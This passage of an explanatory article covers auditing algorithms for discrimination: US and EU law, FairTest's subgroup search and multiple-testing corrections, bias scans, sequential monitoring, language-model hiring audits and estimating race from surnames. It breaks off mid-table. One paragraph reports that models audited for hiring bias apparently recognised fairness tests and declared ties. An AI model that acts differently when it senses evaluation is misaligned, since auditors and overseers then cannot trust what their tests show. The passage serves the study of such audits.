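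The EEOC's action would not bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has already removed them from its regulations, citing the June opinion. OPM kept the requirement that hiring procedures be job related and based on sound job analysis. Its rule took effect on 31 July and changes little in practice for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

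### What employers still face

None of this amends Title VII. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* explains that the opinion does not bind courts and cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Crowell & Moring expects the EEOC to respond to disparate-impact complaints by immediately issuing right-to-sue letters, which allow workers to go to court themselves. Workers could still bring their claims, but they would have to investigate them at their own expense, and they may not know what software the employer used or how other applicants fared.

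Withdrawing the Guidelines could even make it harder for employers to defend themselves. Ogletree Deakins point out that the statute provides the business necessity defence, while the Guidelines gave employers an accepted way to prove it. Courts may keep using the same validation principles because those rest on decades of research and Supreme Court precedent, so an employer that throws away its validation records could lose its best evidence.

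In *Mobley v. Workday*, a private lawsuit over hiring software, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims would have been much harder to bring under a rule that required evidence of likely intent. These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated.

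In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claims. The June opinion expressly does not address age discrimination, because courts applying the Constitution do not scrutinize age classifications as strictly as racial ones. Even if courts adopted the office's reading of Title VII, it would not automatically apply to these applicants.

Some states regulate automated decisions directly. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. A company that uses one hiring model nationwide may therefore need to meet the strictest state standard, whatever federal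 agencies choose to enforce.

### The European standard

European Union law calls it indirect discrimination when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove the justification. For racial and ethnic origin, the law covers goods, services and housing as well as employment, so it can apply to algorithms that Title VII doesn't cover.

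The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). In a mostly Roma district, an electricity company had put meters six or seven metres up on poles, too high for residents to read easily. Elsewhere it installed them less than two metres up. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections, which the Court accepted as legitimate aims. But the Bulgarian court still had to decide whether another measure could achieve those aims with less harm. Even if none could, the practice would be unlawful if the disadvantages to residents were disproportionate to its aims.

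That last condition goes further than Title VII's three steps, under which an employer with a job-related practice wins if no suitable alternative exists. The delivery company's strength test would probably fail in Europe if its correlation with performance were only 0.05, because a test that barely predicts performance is not an appropriate way to choose drivers. If the correlation were 0.30, the company would still have to explain why it could not use the van-unloading trial. Even if no such trial existed, a court could ask whether the improvement in performance justified excluding half the women who applied.

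## Searching for affected subgroups without false alarms

FairTest looks for disparities in subgroups as well as in the whole population, but the more subgroups it checks, the more disparities it will find by chance.

### Gaps that averages hide

A large gap in a small subgroup barely changes the overall gap. Suppose men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a discount code among 1% of a shop's customers, and the shop treats men and women equally among the rest. The overall gap is only about 0.2 points. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out.

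A gap that is visible overall can be much larger in a subgroup. Tramèr and colleagues ran FairTest on the Adult census data and found that 89% of women and 70% of men earned $50,000 or less, a gap of 19 points. Among people with higher education, the gap was about 30 points, with 76% of women and 46% of men earning $50,000 or less.

The search can't include every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set it misclassifies, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). But even groups defined by a few contextual attributes may be far too numerous to check one by one. With 15 contextual attributes, the Adult data contains about 84,000 groups of at least 100 people that can be described with five or fewer attributes. When Tramèr and colleagues expanded the data to 40 attributes, the number rose to more than 200 million.

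### How the tree grows

FairTest narrows the search with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the population into smaller groups. It starts with everyone in the training data and follows these steps:

1. Measure the association between the protected attribute, S, and the output, O, in the current group.
2. Try splitting the group by each contextual attribute. A category such as state gives one part for each value. A number such as age gives two parts, one on each side of a threshold. To choose the threshold, FairTest tries the values in the data and keeps the one that gives the strongest associations, as Singh explains in *Fighting the Fair Fight*, an overview of auditing tools.
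3. Score each split by averaging the association over its parts. If no part has a stronger association than the current group, the score is zero.
4. Stop if no score is higher than the association in the current group.
5. Otherwise, keep the split with the highest score and repeat the steps for each of its parts.

By default, FairTest also stops when a group has fewer than 100 members or when its description already uses five conditions.

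Suppose the shop has training data on 8,000 customers, with equal numbers of men and women in every group. Men are 4 points more likely than women to get a code. FairTest tries three attributes:

| Attribute | Parts | Gap in each part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | North (4,000), south (4,000) | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Age | Under 40 (4,000), 40 or over (4,000) | 6, 2 | 4 |
| Device | App (2,000), website (6,000) | 10, 2 | 6 |

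Device has the highest score, 6, which is more than the overall gap of 4, so FairTest splits the customers into app users and website users. It then examines each group separately. If the gap is 22 points among the 500 app users aged 40 or over and 6 points among the 1,500 younger ones, the average of the two gaps is 14. That is higher than the 10-point gap for all app users, so FairTest splits the app users by age.

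In the first round, FairTest would not have split by age even if age had been the only attribute. The gap was three times as large among younger customers, but the two age groups were equal in size and their average gap was the same as the overall gap. The split would have scored better with mutual information, because that measure grows roughly with the square of a small gap.

The average also gives small parts as much weight as large ones. This helps FairTest find small affected groups, but chance produces larger gaps in small groups. An attribute with many values, such as state, can therefore have the highest average partly by chance.

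### Checking the findings on fresh data

Because the tree is built to find strong associations, the ones it finds tend to be exaggerated. Suppose a shop sends codes to men and women at the same rate of 30%, and a developer examines 200 separate groups, each with 100 men and 100 women. The largest gap will typically be about 19 points, by chance. In new data on the same group, the gap would be zero on average. FairTest therefore builds the tree from one part of the data and calculates the p-values and confidence intervals from another.

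Fresh data doesn't remove every false alarm. The tree found 224 candidate subgroups in the Staples simulation, so about 11 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if none of the associations were real.

FairTest handles this with the Holm-Bonferroni correction. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The table shows a case with five subgroups, along with the thresholds for the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

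| Subgroup | P-value | Holm-Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, A, B, C and D would all count as significant, but only A and B pass under Holm-Bonferroni. The method keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less, but it can miss real associations, possibly including C and D.

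Benjamini-Hochberg instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. It accepts every subgroup in the list down to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold, which here means A, B, C and D. This makes sense if a developer plans to investigate every finding and can tolerate a few false leads.

### A budget for follow-up tests

A developer who tries twenty explanatory factors on the same records might find one that removes the gap only by chance. FairTest therefore requires developers to state in advance how many rounds of investigation they plan, and it sets aside a separate test set for each. After those rounds, developers need new data. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found more efficient ways to reuse test data. FairTest's method is simple, but it depends on the developer's honesty, since nothing prevents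 someone from loading the same file again as a new dataset.

Each extra round leaves less data for the others. In the Staples simulation, FairTest reported 21 subgroups with a budget of one round, 15 with a budget of two and 13 with a budget of three. The most affected subgroup was the same each time.

### What FairTest found

To measure how well the search works, Tramèr and colleagues planted biases in artificial data. They used US census figures to create 988,871 users and gave each one a random yes or no that didn't depend on income. Then they chose ten subgroups defined by location and race and made their higher-income members more likely to get a yes. They varied the size of the subgroups and the strength of the bias and averaged the results over ten trials.

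FairTest could detect gaps as small as 5 percentage points in the larger subgroups. In subgroups of a few hundred people it found gaps of 30 points, according to Singh, but it often missed weak ones. It never reported a bias that the researchers hadn't planted.

A rough calculation shows why disparities in small subgroups are hard to detect. Suppose 200 of a subgroup's 400 members are in the test data, half with higher incomes and half with lower. If 65% of the higher-income members and 35% of the others get a yes, the p-value is about 0.00002, which would survive a correction for 200 tests. If the rates are 55% and 45%, the p-value is about 0.16, so FairTest would discard the subgroup even without a correction.

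The next table shows what happened in four other investigations.

| Data | Subgroups found by the tree | Significant in the test data | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Staples prices | 224 | 100 | 21 |
| Adult census incomes | 108 | 57 | 10 |
| Film recommendations | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Predictions of hospital visits | 33 | 33 | 2 |

More than half of the Staples candidates failed on the test data. Some were probably chance patterns, while others may have been real but too weak to confirm. FairTest left out another 79 because the association in each was no stronger than in a larger group that contained it. Nobody knows how many biases these four datasets contain, so we can't tell from these figures how many FairTest missed.

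The analyses took between one second and one minute on an ordinary laptop. Tramèr and colleagues also compared the tree with a search that picked groups at random from all those that were large enough. FairTest found similarly strong associations after examining between an eighth and a quarter as many groups. This is good evidence that the tree is better than random sampling, but it comes from one dataset, and the researchers had created the extra attributes by shuffling existing ones.

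### A pattern the tree can miss

The tree chooses one attribute at a time, so it can miss a gap that appears only when two attributes are combined. Suppose a shop has equal numbers of men and women in each of these four groups, which are all the same size:

| | New customers | Returning customers |
|---|---|---|
| App | Men 40%, women 20% | Men 20%, women 40% |
| Website | Men 20%, women 40% | Men 40%, women 20% |

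Men are 20 points more likely than women to get a code among new app users and returning website users, and 20 points less likely among returning app users and new website users. Overall, 30% of men and 30% of women get a code. The rates are also 30% for both men and women among all app users, all website users, all new customers and all returning customers. Every split therefore scores zero, so the tree stops and FairTest reports nothing, although every customer belongs to a group with a 20-point gap.

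In real records the rates would rarely balance so exactly, and small chance differences could cause the tree to split anyway. If it happened to split on device or customer type, the next split would reveal the large gaps. But with dozens of other attributes available, it might split on five of those instead and reach its depth limit.

A developer can test pairs of attributes to find disparities that don't show up when each attribute is tested alone. Forty yes-or-no attributes form 780 pairs, and each pair defines four groups, which makes 3,120 groups to test. A computer can do this easily, but that many tests require a stricter correction for multiple testing, and they would still miss disparities that appear only when three attributes are combined.

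### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues use the term fairness gerrymandering for a classifier that looks fair to each broad group but is unfair to combinations of them. In their example, a population is evenly divided by race and sex, and a classifier accepts all Black men and white women but nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

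FairTest would find this one if the developer tested race and included sex among the contextual attributes. After a split by sex, the racial gap would be 100 points in both parts. The discount code disparity is harder to find because the gap between men and women appears only after two further splits.

Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group g by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier is fair if this product is no more than a chosen tolerance, γ, for every group:

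Pr(g) × |Pr(accepted | g) − Pr(accepted)| ≤ γ

Suppose the overall acceptance rate is 50% and γ is 0.005. A group that makes up 20% of the population and has a 3-point gap violates the limit, since 0.2 × 0.03 is 0.006. But a group that makes up 1% could have every member rejected and still pass, since 0.01 × 0.5 is exactly 0.005. Weighting gaps by group size makes sense for reducing total unequal treatment, but it gives small groups little protection. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible combinations.

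Computation is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find a violation, even when simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes define the groups. If a classifier accepts half of all applicants but accepts some group at a different rate, membership in that group helps predict its decisions. Finding the group is therefore as hard as learning a prediction rule from data that no rule fits perfectly, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable in the worst case.

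FairTest's tree is fast because it isn't guaranteed to find the worst-affected group. Kearns and colleagues also used a shortcut in practice, fitting simple regressions to find unfairly treated groups in crime data with 18 protected attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) offers an efficient method with guarantees for a restricted version of the problem, but proves strong limits on extending it to richer families of groups.

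### Scanning for the worst predictions

Trees can also break up an affected group. If a program treats people badly in California and New York, FairTest puts the two states in separate parts and can't recombine them. The bias scan in Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) allows a group to include any set of values for each attribute, such as those two states together, so four attributes with five values each define more than 900,000 groups.

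The scan searches for the group whose actual outcomes differ most from a model's predictions, using a score that measures the difference. It takes one attribute at a time, keeps the others fixed and finds the set of values with the highest score. This is quick because ranking the values leaves only a few of the possible sets to check. The scan cycles through the attributes until the score stops improving. Like the tree, a scan that starts from the whole population could miss a pattern that requires changing two attributes at once, so it is worth repeating the scan from different starting groups.

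To calculate a p-value, Zhang and Neill assume that the model's predictions are right, simulate new outcomes from them and run the whole scan again. They repeat this many times and count how often the best score in a simulation is at least as high as the best score in the real data. The p-value therefore accounts for the huge number of groups searched.

When the researchers planted a bias in 100 simulated records, a standard regression method was better at finding it if it was concentrated in one narrow combination of attributes. The scan was better if the bias was spread over several related combinations, detecting it about 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for the regression. The researchers also applied the scan to predictions based on the Compas scores for reoffending, after adjusting for previous offences. The predictions were too low for men under 25, of whom 60% reoffended,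 compared with a predicted 50%. The scan also found that the predictions were too high for women accused of misdemeanours, but only those with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason for that set of scores, so part of the finding may be chance.

Kearns and colleagues criticised the scan for considering so many groups that it risked overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. The simulated p-values address part of this criticism. Zhang and Neill also checked their findings on held-out records from several datasets. The biases there were in the same direction but smaller, so they seem to have been real but originally overestimated.

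The original scan searches for bad predictions in any group, whether or not a protected attribute is involved. A later version, in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), searches specifically for biases that affect a chosen protected class, which brings it closer to FairTest.

### Multi-differential fairness

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019), in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, require the rates of each outcome to be similar inside every group, G, that is large enough to test:

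e^(−δ) ≤ Pr(outcome | S = s, G) / Pr(outcome | S ≠ s, G) ≤ e^δ

If δ is 0.22, for example, the ratio has to be between about 0.8 and 1.25. Unlike the product that Kearns and colleagues use, this ratio doesn't automatically get smaller for smaller groups.

Their auditing tool first reweights the records so that people with and without the protected attribute have similar characteristics. It then trains a model to predict where the protected attribute and the outcome coincide. If the model does better than chance, the two are linked in some group. Finally, the tool removes the least affected people step by step, leaving those with the strongest disparity.

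In data from Broward County, Florida, the tool identified a group of African-American defendants with little criminal history. They were three times as likely as similar defendants of other races to be classed as high risk for violent reoffending. The researchers also found disparities in smaller groups after adjusting classifiers to be fair overall.

Reweighting has much the same effect as putting all the audited characteristics into E, so it can hide part of the harm if biased policing has affected people's criminal records. Gitiaux and Rangwala let the auditor exclude characteristics, such as a borrower's postcode, that shouldn't count when deciding who is similar.

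### What a clean report means

An audit that finds no disparity doesn't necessarily show that a program is fair. In *KAISEN*, a study of medical audits using synthetic data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that the printed result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong characteristics, or the subgroup was too small to reveal one.

Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. Suppose a program rejects half of all applicants. If it rejects all four members of a group, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 16, which is above the 5% threshold. With five members it is 1 in 32, which is below it. After a Bonferroni correction for 200 groups, the smallest group that could reach significance would have 12 members, all rejected. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for different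 group sizes and rejection rates, so that auditors can see in advance which groups they cannot assess. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the general problem that, as auditors define groups more finely, the uncertainty of each estimate eventually exceeds the disparity.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) distinguishes between flagging groups that a model serves badly and certifying groups that it serves adequately. Certifying requires a different calculation. The auditor resamples the records many times, each time noting the largest error in the estimates across all the groups, after adjusting for group size. The resulting margins of error hold for every group at once, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that, for example, no group's error rate is more than 8 points above average. The margins are wide for small groups, so the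 auditor may be unable to certify them.

Cherian and Candès use a less strict standard for flagging groups because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false assurance of fairness. They examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age in the Compas data, and flagged those whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. They set the method so that, on average, no more than 10% of the flags should be false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also flags individual groups, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

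When data is scarce, it can be better to test whether an affected subgroup exists without trying to identify it. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) does this for groups in which a model's predicted risks are wrong on average. A positive result doesn't show a developer what to fix, but it can justify collecting enough data for a full search.

### When two biases add up

Even a real disparity in a combined group may not come from the combination. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that rates the mental health of imaginary people. Relative to its ratings for a Hindu man, the model adds 3 points of anxiety if the person is a woman and 4 points of depression if the person is Muslim. A Muslim woman gets both additions, so the straight-line distance between her ratings and the Hindu man's is 5 points (√(3² + 4²)). Because this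 distance is larger than for either characteristic alone, many audits would report a special bias against Muslim women, even though the model only added two separate biases.

The researchers tested this common criterion on 150 artificial datasets in which no characteristics interacted, and it wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations. Their own method predicts each combination's result by adding the separate effects of its characteristics, and flags only departures from that prediction. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 combinations. When the researchers planted interactions, it found 84% of them, compared with 32% for an improved version of the common criterion. Their method was less reliable when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, giving at least one false flag in 20% of datasets.

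In an audit of 13 open language models using 10,000 imaginary Indian people, the paper's method flagged 3.0% of the combinations on average, while the common criterion flagged 7.1%. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest effects in every model.

FairTest partly avoids this problem when it measures differences. In the example, the gap in anxiety between men and women is 3 points among both Hindus and Muslims, so FairTest would not list Muslims as a more affected subgroup. Ratios are less reliable for this purpose. If the rates for two groups are 10% and 13% in one place and 40% and 43% in another, the difference is 3 percentage points in both places, but the ratio falls from 1.3 to about 1.08.

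It makes little difference to the Muslim woman whether the model combines separate biases about Muslims and about women or has a bias specific to Muslim women. The distinction matters more to the developer, who could correct the separate biases in the first case but would need to address the combination in the second.

### Monitoring a program in use

A program can become unfair after its release, when the developer updates it or its users change. Tramèr and colleagues built a prototype service that runs FairTest periodically on new data. But false alarms accumulate even when each test is sound. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect two or three a year from a fair program. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset and stopping at the first significant result also makes a false alarm more likely. With five equally spaced tests, the chance is about 14% instead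 of 5%.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a test that an auditor can check at any time. For example, a sceptic could start with $1 and bet that a lender favours group A over group B. The lender decides on applicants in pairs, one from each group. The sceptic's money grows by 20% if the lender approves only the applicant from A, shrinks by 20% if it approves only the applicant from B, and otherwise stays the same.

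If the approval rates are equal, the sceptic can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can raise an alarm at $20 and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often anyone checks the results. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the sceptic needs roughly 100 pairs to reach $20. The real method adjusts the size and direction of each bet according to earlier results, so it detects large gaps faster. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) develops monitors with a similar guarantee, whose estimates are correct at all times with high probability.

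Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, extended this kind of test to many overlapping groups. They use reports from people who believe a system has harmed them, and look for groups that make up a much larger share of the reports than of the system's users. They tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Among 29 groups defined by age and sex, a betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

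Correcting for many groups weakens detection less here than in a single test, because the alarm threshold rises with the logarithm of the number of groups and evidence keeps accumulating as reports arrive. At the 10% error rate that Dai and colleagues used, the threshold is 2.3 for one group, 5.7 for 29 groups and only 10.3 for 2,900. A small group still takes longer to flag than a large one that suffers the same relative harm.

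The reports can be misleading if some groups are more likely than others to complain. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this. If a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it reports at most 25% more often than average for the same amount of harm, its true risk must be at least 1.4 times the average. Under-reporting is harder to correct for in cases like Staples' prices or automated hiring, because people who don't know that others got a better price or an interview have no reason to complain.

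## Hiring decisions and the problem of missing protected data

Rejected job applicants rarely find out who else applied, so lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday* depend heavily on audits of the software. Some auditors compare the outcomes of real applicants from different groups, as FairTest does. Others run a correspondence experiment, submitting the same application under different names and checking whether the decision changes. The two methods can produce different results for the same program.

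### A screener that penalises a postcode

Suppose a company's screening program marks down applicants from one postcode, where many of the city's Black residents live. It ignores names entirely.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the penalised postcode | 200 | 600 |
| Invited from that postcode | 40 | 120 |
| Applicants from elsewhere | 800 | 400 |
| Invited from elsewhere | 480 | 240 |
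| All invited | 520 (52%) | 360 (36%) |

Among the real applicants, the gap is 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 12 to 20). For the experiment, an auditor submits 500 of the résumés twice each, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. The postcode stays the same, so the program makes the same decision both times and the gap is zero.

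The experiment correctly shows that the program doesn't react to names. This is evidence against one kind of disparate treatment, but it doesn't rule out disparate impact. The auditor could also vary the postcode, but would first have to suspect that it matters.

A comparison of real applicants can also miss discrimination. Suppose another program marks down résumés with Black names, but the Black applicants have more experience than the white ones. The two effects could cancel out and produce equal invitation rates. If the company had recorded experience, adding it to E would reveal the gap. The experiment would reveal the gap even without that record, because both versions of a résumé show the same experience.

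### Both methods on the same applicants

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied both methods to applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They had résumés and interview transcripts from 801 people, of whom 45% were Black, 39% white and 10% Hispanic. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to give each applicant a hiring rating from 1 to 5.

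The results for real applicants depended on the cut-off rating for success. If only a rating of 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise, and the researchers couldn't tell from them whether the model was biased or some groups were better qualified.

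The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. They then tested eight models, which generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the request, told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

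Removing names and pronouns from the real applications had little effect on the selection ratios. The researchers could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text, which might mention a job that mostly women do or contain traces of a dialect. An employer that hides names would automatically pass a name-swapping test, but the disparities among its real applicants could stay much the same.

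### Newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger experiment on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model was shown one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

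Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, output "yes" for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. In a field experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, the gap was 1.6 points.

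Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 basic profiles in each field under 40 names. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

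Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings. This was roughly twice the largest effect for any racial group, although the data were not sufficient to establish that list order really had a larger effect than race.

### Why the audits disagree

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of their study, suggest that the preference for women and minorities comes from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try, among other things, to correct biases. Gao and colleagues think so too, and they found that models favouring Black names also tended to favour women, which fits a common cause. But neither team tested models before and after post-training, so their results do not establish that language models used to favour white applicants and that developers have since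 overcorrected.

The two studies even found opposite results for GPT-3.5, which favoured minority candidates for the teaching jobs and white candidates for the entry-level ones. The researchers used versions of the model released several months apart and gave it very different tasks. In one study it read a long application, summarised it and chose a rating, while in the other it read a short profile and answered in one word. Because the larger study included only one model from 2023, its result can't separate the effect of the model's age from the effect of the task.

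Sample size and statistical corrections explain some of the difference between the two 2026 studies. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models were about a point or less, which is detectable in 24,024 pairs but easy to miss in a smaller study. Vohra and Ravikiran also combined the results of their five models. Only one of these, Qwen3.5-397B, was also tested by Gao and colleagues, who found a gap of about one point in favour of Black names.

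The choice of applicants matters because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the applicant is near the borderline. A pool of obviously strong candidates will show no gap, even if the program scores some names slightly lower. Averaging results over men and women can also hide bias. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary by the researchers, reports that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men in an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés.

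Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications with names from four racial groups, the models always declared a tie. Asked later what the request was for, they described such comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also declared ties when identical applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a racial preference. Auditors can learn very little from this kind of comparison either way. Mixing applicants of different quality disguised the purpose much better, and the models then mentioned bias only 2% of the time.

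Even a careful audit can go wrong when it uses only a subset of its data. When Vohra and Ravikiran checked the wording of their requests, they at first saw a drop of 0.32 rating points for Black names. The Black names in that subset happened to appear on weaker applications, and the drop shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. A company auditing its own screener should therefore test the exact model, instructions and type of decision it uses, on applicants like its own.

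### Résumés that follow population patterns

Yu and colleagues built the résumés for their causal audit from population statistics, which gave them experimental control while preserving the patterns that create proxies. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations. Four language models and four models that also read images scored each résumé from 0 to 100.

In 80 cases, each a combination of model, occupation, format and protected attribute, the résumés didn't state the applicant's sex or race or include a photo. The researchers still found a direct effect of sex or race in 49 of them, and they attribute this to the models guessing it from other details. Some of these effects could be artefacts, because the researchers merged the categories of some variables before estimating the effects. For example, if a merged category still contained both typically male and typically female names,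 an effect of names could look like a direct effect of sex. Adding photos noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

In 53 of the 120 cases, sex or race affected scores through both qualifications and proxies. A name-swapping experiment would miss the part of the effect that ran through qualifications or addresses, and a simple comparison of average scores would combine all the parts.

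### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant may want to know whether bias changed the decision in their case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that resets an applicant's protected attributes to a common baseline, runs the program again and records the change in score. If the decision also changes, the audit flags it for review.

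Barach tested this method on simple models trained on the Adult census data and the Compas data, not on real hiring software. In the Adult test, which treated a prediction of high income as a job applicant's success, 8.0% of decisions changed. Only 0.9% were rejections that became successes. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if they had chosen cases by group membership. This comparison favors the method because Barach defines a harmed person by the same test that ranks the cases.

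Like a name swap, the audit misses disparities that arise through other attributes. In the Adult test, women's success rate was 7.8% of men's, and correcting every flagged decision raised it to only 44.9%. Education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate, still carried information about sex. The method also requires the auditor to know each person's protected attributes, as does any comparison of real applicants.

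### Guessing race and sex

Companies often lack this information. Gaebler and colleagues had to judge the race and sex of the Texas applicants from their interview videos. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 American enforcement actions and found that missing data on protected groups was a recurring obstacle. When the insurer Allstate settled a case about racially discriminatory premiums, nobody could notify potential class members directly, because Allstate didn't record its customers' race.

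Auditors can estimate race from surnames and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census data to calculate:

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results for all the races still need scaling to add up to 1. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Given the neighbourhood, the applicant is three times as likely to be Black as white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black rises from 50% to 75%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

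American regulators have used this method. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of race to detect disparities in car loans. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, specified a version of BISG for measuring who saw housing advertisements.

Auditors usually infer sex from first names, often using official records of how many boys and girls received each name. The same spelling can indicate different sexes in different places. Juan is a man's name in Spanish, but it is also the Latin-alphabet spelling of a character common in Chinese women's names.

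### How wrong guesses change the gap

Mistakes in labelling applicants' race make a gap look smaller when they are unrelated to the outcome. The postcode screener invites 52% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants. If an auditor mislabels a random fifth of each group, the rates will appear to be about 49% and 39%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 9.6, and the ratio of the rates rises from 0.69 to just over 0.80, which is enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

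In practice, mistakes in guessing applicants' race are seldom random. Suppose the auditor knows only the applicants' postcodes. Of the 800 applicants from the penalised postcode, 75% are Black, while two-thirds of the 1,200 from other postcodes are white. If the auditor gives everyone the likelier label, all 800 count as Black and all 1,200 count as white. The program invited 20% of the applicants labelled Black and 60% of those labelled white, so the gap appears to be 40 points.

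The auditor can get a more accurate estimate by using the probabilities as weights. Each applicant from the penalised postcode then has a weight of 0.75 in the rate for Black applicants and 0.25 in the rate for white applicants. The weighted rates are 36% for Black applicants and 52% for white applicants, which exactly match the true rates. They match because the program treats Black and white applicants from the same postcode alike.

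Now suppose another program ignores postcodes but penalises Black applicants directly, inviting 36% of them and 52% of white applicants from every postcode. The true gap is again 16 points, but the estimates are very different:

| Program penalises | True gap | Gap with the likelier label | Gap with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One postcode | 16 points | 40 points | 16 points |
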